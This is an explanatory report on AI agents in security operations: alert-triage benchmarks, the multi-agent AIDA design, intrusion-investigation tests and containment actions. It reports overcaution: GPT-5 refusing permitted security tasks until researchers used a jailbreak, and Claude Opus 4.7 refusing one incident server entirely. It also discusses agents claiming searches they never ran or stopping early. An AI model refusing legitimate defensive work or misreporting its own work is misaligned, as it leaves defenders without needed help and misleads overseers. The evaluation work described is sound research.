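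Wrong dismissals are also harder to discover, since analysts may never reopen the alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 real alerts that analysts at a university SOC had worked through with an AI assistant. The assistant and the analyst gave opposite verdicts on seven, and each time the assistant had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The assistant called 38 other alerts benign, and the analysts agreed every time. All 38 may have been harmless, but the study could not have revealed a wrong dismissal that the analyst accepted, because the analysts read the assistant's reasoning before they decided and nobody rechecked the alerts independently.

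### Five agent designs, one set of alerts

Measuring wrong dismissals requires alerts whose true cause is known. Tsegai and colleagues built a test from such alerts, ALERT-BENCH, in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded network and computer activity through Wazuh, a free SIEM. Earlier researchers had already marked which events in the recording belonged to an attack. The test uses 1,247 of the alerts that Wazuh's rules raised, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from harmless routine activity.

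Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each agent started with a single alert and had to find any other evidence itself. It could fetch related alerts, search for a user name or address, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual patterns. The counts below follow from the study's reported results.

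| Design | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
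| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed the most.

The designs often missed different attacks. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, so a SOC that ran all five and escalated any alert that at least one of them escalated would have missed only 12%. It would also have escalated 143 of the harmless alerts (14%), which is more than most teams could handle. Self-Consistency used a majority vote instead, and its result suggests that majority voting is a poor rule for triage. It gives a wrong dismissal the same weight as a wrong escalation, although a wrong dismissal does far more harm.

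### Why the agents dismissed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three habits behind these results.

**Agents treated empty searches as a sign of safety.** ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, dismissed 80%.

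Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 82% of these alerts were harmless. Since 82% of all alerts in the test were harmless, these dismissals were no more reliable than dismissing every alert. If only 0.1% of alerts were harmful, dismissing them this way would appear almost perfectly accurate.

Searching for longer didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. It made more searches than Direct-Prompt and more often ended with no records at all. When both designs found records, they escalated about the same share of attacks. Part of this pattern may arise because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise, so an empty search did not necessarily cause the wrong dismissal that followed it. In about two-thirds of the wrong dismissals,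 the agent had found at least some records, so empty searches can't account for all the missed attacks.

A SOC can instruct its agent not to dismiss an alert just because a lookup returns nothing. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of how agents investigate intrusions with varying amounts of log data, tells agents that an empty lookup doesn't make an alert a false positive, since the original record may no longer be available.

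**Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected.** Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong.

The two designs made opposite errors. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, and the number of harmless alerts it escalated rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly changed escalations to dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving new records, so in those cases it was only reinterpreting what it had already read. A SOC that asks an assistant "are you sure?" may therefore get a different answer that is no better than the first.

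**Agents did no extra checking before they dismissed an alert.** A dismissal usually ends the investigation, so it should need at least as much evidence as an escalation. The number of searches before a dismissal and before an escalation differed by at most 25% in any design. Four of the five designs had found less evidence when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

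### AIDA: a verdict, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA to counter these habits. It divides the work among three language-model agents and one ordinary program. They share a ledger, a running record to which they can add entries but from which they can't delete any. For each alert:

1. The Strategist, the agent that leads the investigation, decides what to search for, with a limit of five searches per round.
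2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs each search and notes in the ledger whether it found records, found nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it. If it has used all five searches, it must decide on what it has.
4. The Adversary, a second agent, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
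5. The Judge, a third agent, weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or asks for another round, up to a maximum of three.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

The mail-server run at the start of this section came from AIDA. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert. The Adversary objected that the Strategist had cited only the frequency of the logins, and that repeated logins from one internal address were consistent with a mail program reconnecting. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert.

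On the same 1,247 alerts, still with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, 12 of them harmless. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. An alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $330 a day.

#### Where the improvement came from

The Adversary and the Judge appear to have contributed little to the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, always correctly, but each time it changed an escalation into a dismissal, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss. It also never requested a second round on any of the 1,247 alerts.

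Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with some of its agents removed on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which came from attacks. The Strategist alone and the full team each caught 50 of the 54. The full team escalated only one harmless alert, compared with five for the Strategist, but processed more than five times as much text.

The Strategist works much like ReAct, with the same limit of five searches, yet on its own it missed only 7% of attack alerts. Its instructions are probably the main reason. They say that missing an attack is much worse than escalating needlessly, and they tell the agent to try other search terms and time windows when a search returns nothing, and not to treat a lack of related events as evidence that an alert is harmless. If the instructions explain most of the difference, a SOC could get much of AIDA's benefit by rewriting its own agent's instructions, which costs almost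 nothing. Tsegai and colleagues did not run ReAct with these instructions, so their results don't show how much of the difference came from the instructions and how much from the ledger.

The Judge is still worth having because it prevents false alarms. Without its 31 reversals, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts instead of 12. At these rates, a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, would have about 126 needless escalations a day without the Judge and about 35 with it.

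### What the results would mean in an ordinary SOC

AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in the test, or about 1.2%. This figure is more useful than its overall escalation rate of 18.4%, because 18% of the alerts came from attacks and even an assistant with no errors would have escalated those.

If both error rates stayed the same in a SOC where 0.1% of alerts come from attacks, AIDA would escalate about 1.3% of alerts. A team that receives 3,000 alerts a day would get about 38 escalations, around 35 of them false alarms, compared with about 550 escalations at the test's rate. About one in 32,000 dismissed alerts would come from an attack, compared with one in 145 in the test. In the previous section's example, the threshold for rechecking was one in 10,000. By that threshold, this SOC could leave AIDA's dismissals unchecked, but a SOC with the test's mix of alerts would need to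 recheck them.

There is good reason to doubt that the error rates would stay the same. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of a website for hidden pages or weaknesses in WordPress, the software that ran it. The other five came from scans of network services and from an attacker gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, but an attacker with administrator rights is a much more urgent problem than one who is still scanning a website.

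The type of alert in the test is also nearly enough to identify the attacks. Two of Wazuh's rules, both for failed web requests, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. Nobody could have known this before seeing the labels, and at most companies failed web requests are often harmless. But it means that ALERT-BENCH hardly tests whether an agent can distinguish an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule, which is the problem an analyst faces when the 2 a.m. login might belong to a clerk on holiday.

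AIDA's instructions also suit this test well. They tell the agent that a scanning alert may itself contain the only evidence there is. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

AIDA also ran, without further changes, on a second recording with a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 (6%) came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of these and escalated two harmless alerts. It missed one attack alert because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then relied on the same incomplete evidence. The result is encouraging, but both recordings come from the same family of data sets, and the five simpler designs ran only on the first.

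The choice of model can matter as much as the design. On the 300-alert set, AIDA made the same number of each kind of mistake with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size to Qwen, it caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts. With GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times as large as either small model, it missed 39% of them. A SOC that changes the model in a working assistant therefore needs to measure the assistant's error rates again.

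### CORTEX and tests of newer models

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that also divides triage among several agents. One agent sorts each alert into one or more of seven types of case, such as a new user account or two logins from places implausibly far apart. Specialised agents then collect evidence for each type, and a final agent writes the report. If any specialised agent proposes escalating the alert, CORTEX escalates it, which makes wrong dismissals less likely. AIDA's Judge, by contrast, can overrule a proposal to escalate.

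Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on records from real SOCs. Compared with a single agent that had the same tools, it reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2% and raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

However, the published results don't include a false-negative rate, and a system with an F1 score of 0.78 could miss anywhere from 0% to 36% of attacks. CORTEX's false-positive rate also looks high next to AIDA's 1.2%, although the two systems handled different alerts and Wei and colleagues define the rate in an unusual way.

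Newer models do well when they are given the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the relevant traffic. GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 attacks and escalated none of the 80 harmless alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 54 attacks and escalated seven harmless alerts. These agents had to analyse a file but not work out which logs to search, which is where many of the ALERT-BENCH agents went wrong. GPT-5 also refused some of the wider set of tasks as violations of its usage policy, until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. A SOC would need a better solution, since an assistant may be most likely to refuse when the evidence looks most like an attack.

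*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests an agent that also decides whether alerts come from real attacks. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks, a rate close to AIDA's, but flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases as attacks. The table shows the effect each system's false alarms would have in a SOC with a 0.1% base rate.

| System | Attacks as a share of the test | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | False alarms per 100,000 alerts at a 0.1% base rate |
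|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA with GPT-4.1 | 18% | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | About 1,200 |
| SIR agent | 60% | 14 of 475 | 85 of 319 | About 26,600 |
| GPT-5, evidence supplied | 41% | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 | Between 0 and about 3,700 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, evidence supplied | 41% | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 | About 8,700 |

GPT-5's range is wide because a model that wrongly escalates 3.7% of harmless alerts still has about a 5% chance of getting 80 in a row right. The four systems handled different alerts, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it does show that agents with similar rates of missed attacks can create very different amounts of work.

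None of these tests covers a model as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, but every alert in the test came from a real attack. The results are evidence of how well agents investigate, but they can't show how often an agent would dismiss a real attack or escalate a harmless alert. The newest models may well do much better than GPT-4.1 at triage, but a SOC that wants to rely on one will have to measure that itself.

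### Local knowledge and changing alerts

The lack of local knowledge that practitioners complained about in interviews also held back the assistant in the university study. Banstola and colleagues found that the assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which fires when a computer uses a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. This might be alarming at a bank, but the analysts knew that students at a university do it all the time. The assistant had no tool it could have used to find that out.

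REFINE supplies such knowledge by extracting it from analysts' past decisions. A language model studies 100 past alerts of one type, together with the analysts' verdicts, then writes triage instructions for an agent and repeatedly revises them. REFINE accepts only versions that would have escalated every real threat among the past alerts, and picks the one with the fewest mistakes. If no version qualifies, people continue to triage that type of alert.

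Chen and colleagues tested this on four types of alert from a large company's SOC, using DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that companies can run on their own machines. With no local instructions, the model missed 23% of threats in one type of alert and 17% in another. With REFINE's instructions, it missed none of the past threats, as the method requires. On 150 later alerts of each type, it missed no threats in three types and 19% in the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs.

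Two general-purpose methods that optimised overall accuracy did much worse on that fourth type, missing 42% and 51% of the later threats. A method that optimises accuracy can score higher by dismissing more harmless alerts, even if it misses a few more attacks. REFINE does not allow that trade-off on past alerts, but this creates more work for analysts. For alerts about stolen password data, REFINE's instructions caught all 19 later threats but also escalated about half of the harmless alerts.

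A perfect record on past alerts is weaker evidence than it seems. For the stolen-password alerts, REFINE had only eight past threats to learn from, and an agent that misses 30% of threats would still catch all eight about 6% of the time. The test also treated the analysts' verdicts as correct, so if an analyst had wrongly dismissed an attack, the test would have marked the agent correct for dismissing it too.

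Because alerts and priorities change, Chen and colleagues recommend that analysts check samples of the alerts the agent has closed, and that the SOC produce new instructions as soon as analysts find a missed threat. But at a 0.1% base rate, an analyst checking 100 dismissed alerts a week, as in the previous section, would find a missed attack only about once every six years if the assistant were as reliable as AIDA. If the assistant then began missing ten times as many attacks, the analyst would still take about seven months, on average, to find the first one.

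## Investigation: finding out what the attacker did and writing it up

After an alert is escalated, investigators have to work out how the attacker got in, which machines and accounts the attacker reached, what the attacker took, and what is still there. They work from logs and often from a forensic copy of a disk, which is a read-only copy of the files on a machine.

The last of these is easy to get wrong. Attackers expect to be discovered, so they often install several ways to return, called persistence mechanisms or footholds. A foothold might be a scheduled task that restarts a malicious program every night, an extra login key, a hidden administrator account, or the second phone in the 2 a.m. example. Removing four footholds out of five may achieve very little, because the attacker can use the fifth to reinstall the other four.

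### Ten compromised servers

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this work. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, set up ten cloud servers (eight Linux, two Windows), broke into them with real attacks, and copied the disks. They chose the attacks to resemble those on 372 servers that real attackers had compromised.

Each agent received the disk copy, along with a security product's alerts, its list of known software weaknesses and its check of the server's settings. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had raised an alert, so the agent had to find traces of the rest on the disk. It then had to write reports on the intrusion and the server's weaknesses, and a cleanup plan.

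Wang and colleagues scored these reports against 280 checkpoints, each covering one thing that a good investigator would find or fix. For each checkpoint, a report could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, citing evidence and identifying the right cause) and up to two for planning (proposing a fix that is correct and complete).

All 23 models tested ran in the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 72.4%, scoring 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. No model found and fixed everything on any server.

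That average leaves out the tenth server, where a malicious software package had stolen passwords and spread itself to other projects, because Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at it. If the refusal counted as zero, Opus 4.7's average would fall to about 65% and it would rank seventh, while Claude Opus 4.6 would lead with 68%. A SOC can't skip an incident because its assistant refuses to investigate it, so the lower figure is the better guide for choosing a model.

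#### What the agents missed

The 23 models detected an average of 75.4% of malicious programs, files and network addresses, but only 58.8% of footholds. Alerts often lead straight to a running program, whereas a foothold may be one line in an ordinary settings file that does nothing until the next restart, so an agent has to search for it. A conventional disk scanner detected only 43.6% of malicious items and 2.1% of footholds.

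On one of the Linux servers, for example, the attacker guessed the administrator's password, installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, and created three footholds: a scheduled task, a system service, and a change to a file that runs whenever the administrator opens a command line. All 23 models found the task and the service, but fifteen, including Opus 4.6, missed the changed file completely. A team that relied on one of those fifteen reports could have run the attacker's code again just by logging in to check the clean-up.

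Another checkpoint was for searching every place where attackers usually hide footholds. Most models scored at or near zero on this checkpoint for that server.

On one of the Windows servers, the agents mostly missed how the attacker got in, which was by guessing a weak help-desk password and signing in through remote desktop. Nearly every model found the disguised service and the stolen passwords that the attacker left behind, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing the help-desk password. Under the other models' plans, the attacker could probably have signed in the same way the next day.

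If an assistant finds each foothold with probability q, and its misses are independent, it finds all n footholds on a machine with probability qⁿ. The first row below uses the average foothold score in SecRespond, and the other two use scores for Opus 4.7. These scores include points for evidence and cause, so they only approximate the share of footholds found.

| Chance of finding each foothold | All 3 found | All 5 found | All 8 found |
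|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (average model) | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| 68% (Opus 4.7) | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 88% (Opus 4.7 with a written routine) | 68% | 53% | 36% |

One of the ten servers had eight footholds. Even an assistant that finds 88% of footholds would usually miss at least one on a server like that. Rebuilding a badly compromised machine from a clean backup is often safer than relying on anyone's list of things to delete, but the team still needs to know when the attacker arrived so it can choose a backup from before that date.

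#### What a written routine changed

The routine in the table's last row came from Alibaba's incident response work. It described how experts search a machine and organise repairs, but included nothing about the ten servers. With the routine, Opus 4.7's foothold scores rose from 68% to 88% for detection and from 49% to 75% for planning. GPT-5.4's planning score on the cryptocurrency server rose from 26% to 83%.

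*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) similarly reports that models got better results when they followed set investigation steps than when they reasoned freely. A SOC that already has good playbooks could therefore improve its assistant with little extra work by giving it those playbooks.

The routine didn't always help. With it, the detection score of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, fell by 12 percentage points on one server and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model stopped looking after the listed steps, although these attacks had left traces elsewhere. A playbook for an assistant should therefore present its steps as a minimum.

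Some of the planning gains may also reflect how the test awards points. A plan earns its completeness point only if it covers matters such as checking that the fix worked and watching for side effects. The basic instructions for the Linux servers asked for a prioritised plan but didn't mention these checks. An agent that proposed the right fix and nothing else would get half marks. GPT-5.5's 36.0% for planning, against 70.7% for detection, doesn't necessarily mean most of its fixes were wrong. Wang and colleagues say the usual fault was an incomplete repair, such as removing a malicious file but leaving stolen passwords in use.

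#### AI models as judges

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each graded the reports using the checklist, and Wang and colleagues averaged their scores. Using models as graders makes it practical to grade hundreds of long reports, but one of the three was also the top-scoring model in the test.

There is fairly good evidence that the judges' scores are reliable. Any two judges gave the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints, and none noticeably favoured models from its own developer. A security expert graded reports on 60 of the checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores differed from the judges' by an average of only 0.15 points, and the judges were slightly stricter.

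That comparison shows that the judges apply the checklist much as one expert would, but not whether the checklist is right. An agent gets no credit for finding a real problem that the checklist omits, and may lose nothing for calling a harmless file malicious if no checkpoint covers that file. The judges also assessed the repair plans only as text. Nobody carried them out to see whether the attacker could still get back in, which is what a SOC cares about most.

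### Searching without an alert

SecRespond's agents knew from the start that an attacker had broken in. But in threat hunting, an analyst has no alert and searches the logs without knowing whether there is anything to find. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on threat hunting in April 2026. Each agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and had to report the exact time of every malicious event. The attacks came from 106 recorded attack procedures, with names and times changed so that models couldn't recognise them.

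Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly reporting an average of only 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic (a stage or aim of an attack, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine). Opus 4.6 reached that level for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models for none.

Kumar runs Simbian, a company that sells AI agents for SOCs. Simbian's announcement of the test covers 11 models and gives a very different figure for Opus 4.6, an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports both kinds of score for the larger test, 0.46 for coverage and 4.49% of all malicious events. Both scores can be true if some tactics leave thousands of records and others only a few, because an agent that finds most of the rare events but few of the common ones will do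 reasonably well on an average across tactics and badly on a count of events.

An investigator can discover an attack without listing every malicious record. If a password-guessing attack leaves a thousand failed logins, finding ten is enough, but an agent that reported only those ten would score 1%. The 3.8% therefore understates how well the agents would do in practice. The 46% is closer to what a SOC needs to know, but it is still poor, because Simbian also reports that every model effectively missed whole categories of attack.

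The correct answers came from detection rules written in Sigma, a public format that many SIEMs support. A SIEM that ran the same rules would presumably find most of these events within seconds. A sensible SOC would run the rules first and give the agent the results, so the test is a better measure of unaided searching than of how an agent would perform in a real SOC.

The agents could run up to 50 searches each, but according to Black Hat MEA, some stopped making progress before using them all because they treated the task as finished. In a real incident, such an agent's report could look the same as one from an agent that had searched everything. A SOC can reduce the risk by requiring the agent to list the machines, accounts and periods it has covered, and having an ordinary program compare that list with the organisation's inventory.

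Simbian has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a product that surrounds a model with other software. It says this software lets the product reach 95% accuracy in customers' networks, but doesn't say what counts as accurate. Its claim that models need such software is still plausible, given how much a written routine improved the scores in SecRespond.

### Why question-answering tests give higher scores

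Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.8% in the hunt but 78.2% for detection in SecRespond, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, and scores rise further when researchers ask an agent specific questions.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on Boss of the SOC, a public contest from Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM. Contestants search the logs of an invented company and answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, earned 92.1% and 91.4%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%.

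A specific question spares the agent much of the investigation. In the 2 a.m. example, the question "Which phone did the attacker register?" reveals that the attacker registered a phone, so the agent only has to look it up. An agent asked to find out what the attacker did must first think of checking for new phones, and it has no clear sign of when to stop looking.

The contest also gives agents a hint after a wrong answer, though they lose points for it. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents received the answers to earlier questions. In a real investigation, an agent that misidentified the first compromised machine might carry the mistake through the rest of its work.

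The contest data has also been public since 2017, so models may have learned the answers in training. Kassianik and colleagues checked this by asking the models the questions again without logs or tools.

| Model | No logs, question only | No logs, earlier answers supplied | With logs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
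| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 could earn three-quarters of the points without opening a log, so its 93.9% is weak evidence of its skill as an investigator. Fable 5's 88.4% is better evidence because it scored low without logs. That low score could partly mean that it was less willing to guess, but it must have found most of its answers in the logs when it had them. The newest models in this test seem able to answer specific questions about an intrusion well.

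More searching didn't reliably lead to better answers. Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls over the whole contest, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's budget per question raised its score by only 0.9 percentage points. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that an agent often keeps searching after it has missed the log field that mattered.

They also found that results can change even when a model's name stays the same. When they reran the contest later with the three GPT-5.6 versions, each scored 12 to 15 percentage points lower. They couldn't identify the cause because the status of their OpenAI account had changed in between, and the provider's systems might have changed too. A SOC that buys access to a model over the internet should rerun its own tests regularly.

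#### Other tests of investigation

The test by Jajodia and colleagues, whose triage results appear in the previous section, has 25 incidents with 229 questions in addition to its 135 alerts. The incident material comes from websites that train security analysts and covers network recordings, computer memory, malicious files, phishing emails and logs. The researchers tried to word the questions so that they gave away less of the answer. They asked whether there was any evidence of a port scan (a search for open network services) and, if so, where it came from, rather than asking which address carried it out. They also removed names that might remind a model of published solutions.

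Of the 11 models the researchers tested, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still had plenty of room for improvement. Even the reworded questions tell an agent which kinds of activity to check for. The researchers also assumed all the evidence was intact, but an attacker may delete logs.

Two other tests also use questions. One, *ExCyTIn-Bench*, has 7,542 questions generated from the logs of a controlled Microsoft cloud system with 57 tables of data. To answer each question, an agent has to follow a chain of evidence through several tables. This tests whether the agent can connect clues, but the question still gives it a starting point.

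Meta's CyberSOCEval uses multiple-choice questions about malware and about reports on attackers. The security company SentinelOne objects in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* that the agent never has to look for a source of logs, ask a follow-up question or decide when to stop. A good score shows that a model can interpret evidence someone else has selected, which is useful for an assistant that explains evidence to an analyst, but the score is weak support for letting an agent declare an investigation complete.

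A SOC can test for that with its own past incidents. It could give the agent the original alert and logs, withhold the final report, and compare the footholds and accounts the agent finds with those the team eventually found. The old report may be incomplete too, so the SOC should check anything extra the agent finds before counting it as a mistake.

### Errors in written reports

An assistant can investigate well and still write a misleading report. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues, who found that incident summaries written entirely by language models often left out key details and introduced factual errors. Summaries that people helped write were more reliable.

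Invented facts and omissions need different checks. A reviewer can check an invented fact against the log it is supposed to come from. But a summary of the 2 a.m. attack could leave out the second phone and still contain only true sentences, so to find an omission the reviewer has to know what the report should have contained.

#### Tying statements to evidence

DeepFaith is a system that reduces unsupported statements. It works in four steps:

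1. An ordinary program turns the findings of a separate attack-detection system into labelled text: the likely stage of the attack, the events, their times, and the reason for any action taken.
2. The program puts this text into a prompt that tells the language model to make no claims beyond it.
3. The model writes the report, with more cautious wording where the detection system was less certain.
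4. A checker splits the report into individual claims and compares each one with the evidence. If too few have support, the model writes the report again.

The score in the last step is the share of claims that are supported. Phan and colleagues report that DeepFaith raised it from 0.68 to 0.92 on simulated attacks in a test network. A separate score for the timeline, which measures how many of the reported events match key times in the evidence, rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

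A score of 0.92 means that about one claim in twelve lacks support, so someone still has to check every claim that matters. If these errors were independent, a notice with ten factual claims would have a 57% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a report with forty would have a 96% chance.

The score also doesn't penalize omissions. A report consisting of one true sentence would get a perfect 1.0. The score is also based on comparing the report with what the detection system found, which may be wrong. On one of the SecRespond servers, the attacker had forged the date on a malicious file. A report that repeated the forged date would count as fully supported, even though its timeline would be false.

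The cautious wording in the third step could prevent overstatements, such as the description of the control server as "confirmed" in the university SOC's report, but only if the detection system's confidence is well calibrated.

#### Searches that never happened

A language model can also claim to have done work it didn't do. "I checked the mail logs and found no other recipients" reads the same whether the agent ran that search, ran it on the wrong dates, or never ran it. If the claim is wrong, it is especially dangerous because it discourages anyone else from looking.

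SecRespond would not reliably catch an agent's false claims about its own work. Under its rules, an agent loses all the detection points for a finding if it invents a file or log, but the judges read only the agent's reports, not the record of the commands it ran. An agent that falsely claimed to have searched the whole disk might have received credit for the search.

A program can catch most false claims of this kind without using a language model. The software that runs the agent's searches can record each search's time, exact wording and result where the agent can't edit them. AIDA's ledger, described in the previous section, works much like this. The report then has to cite an entry for every search it mentions, and the program rejects any citation to an entry that doesn't exist. A person still needs to judge whether the cited search supports the sentence that cites it.

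Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose a similar rule for a future test modelled on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. To name the type of attack under way, an agent would have to cite at least two separate pieces of evidence, such as log entries. It could also answer "uncertain". That option is also valuable in real reports, because an agent forced to give a definite answer will sometimes guess.

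#### Evidence and notices

A court, an insurer or a second investigator may want to see the evidence behind an assistant's report. The SOC should therefore keep the original logs, an untouched disk copy and the record of searches so that someone else can repeat the work. A saved search is better for this than a screenshot because it can be rerun.

Cleaning up can destroy evidence. Wang and colleagues told their agents to recommend backing up or quarantining malicious files instead of deleting them. An assistant without that instruction might propose deleting the only copy of a program that would have shown what the attacker stole. Copying the disk before repairs begin is safest, although a team may have to contain the attack first.

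Mistakes matter more once they reach a regulator. Suppose the engineering firm's assistant drafts a notice that says "there is no evidence that personal data left the network". That sentence could mean that complete network logs show no transfer, that the logs for those hours are missing, or that the assistant never looked. Only the first is reassuring, and sending the notice in either of the other cases may mislead the regulator and delay a warning to employees whose bank details the attacker now has.

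The reporting deadlines usually leave a lawyer enough time to read such a draft. But an unsupported sentence can sound as convincing as a true one, so the lawyer also needs the evidence beside each statement, or an analyst who can find it. If the network logs are missing, an accurate first notice would say that someone used the clerk's account to open payroll files from 2 a.m., that the firm has no network records for that period, and that it does not yet know whether the files left the network.

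## Containment: cutting off accounts and machines

Containment takes effect at once, whereas a lawyer can correct a mistake in a draft notice before it leaves the firm. If an assistant isolates the wrong server at 2 a.m., everything that depends on it will stop before anyone reads the assistant's reasons.

### What each action stops and breaks

Responders mostly rely on four actions.

| Action | What it stops | What it breaks | How easily a team can undo it |
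|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Remote control of the machine, theft of its data, and spread to other machines | Everything on the machine that needs the network, and anything elsewhere that relies on it | Usually with one click, but some machines lose the link that carries the release order |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins with that account | The owner's work, and any program that signs in with the account | Within seconds |
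| Block an address | Traffic to and from one network address or website | Harmless services that share the address | Quickly, once someone works out which block caused the trouble |
| Reset credentials | Use of a stolen password or key | Sign-ins by the owner, and by programs that stored the old password | Not directly; the owner and the programs need the new password |

Isolation is the most disruptive of the four. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, a manual for its endpoint tool, explains that an isolated machine keeps only its link to Microsoft's security service. An analyst can normally release the machine with a button, but Microsoft warns that it may not recover if it reaches the web through a proxy (an intermediate server that handles a company's web traffic). An isolated machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN loses even its link to the security service. If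 a Windows machine stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces a release. Each script works on one machine and expires after three days.

Isolating one machine can also cut off many others. A single physical server often runs dozens of virtual machines, and if it runs them on Microsoft's Hyper-V, isolating the server blocks the traffic of every one. An assistant that has only a server's name from an alert needs the organisation's inventory to tell how many machines it is about to disconnect.

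Disabling an account is less disruptive, and the security company Sophos says its analysts can restore access in seconds. But an attacker who has already signed in may be able to keep working, so responders usually end the account's open sessions as well. The payroll clerk's attacker had an open session and a second registered phone that could defeat a password reset, so stopping that attacker would take several actions together.

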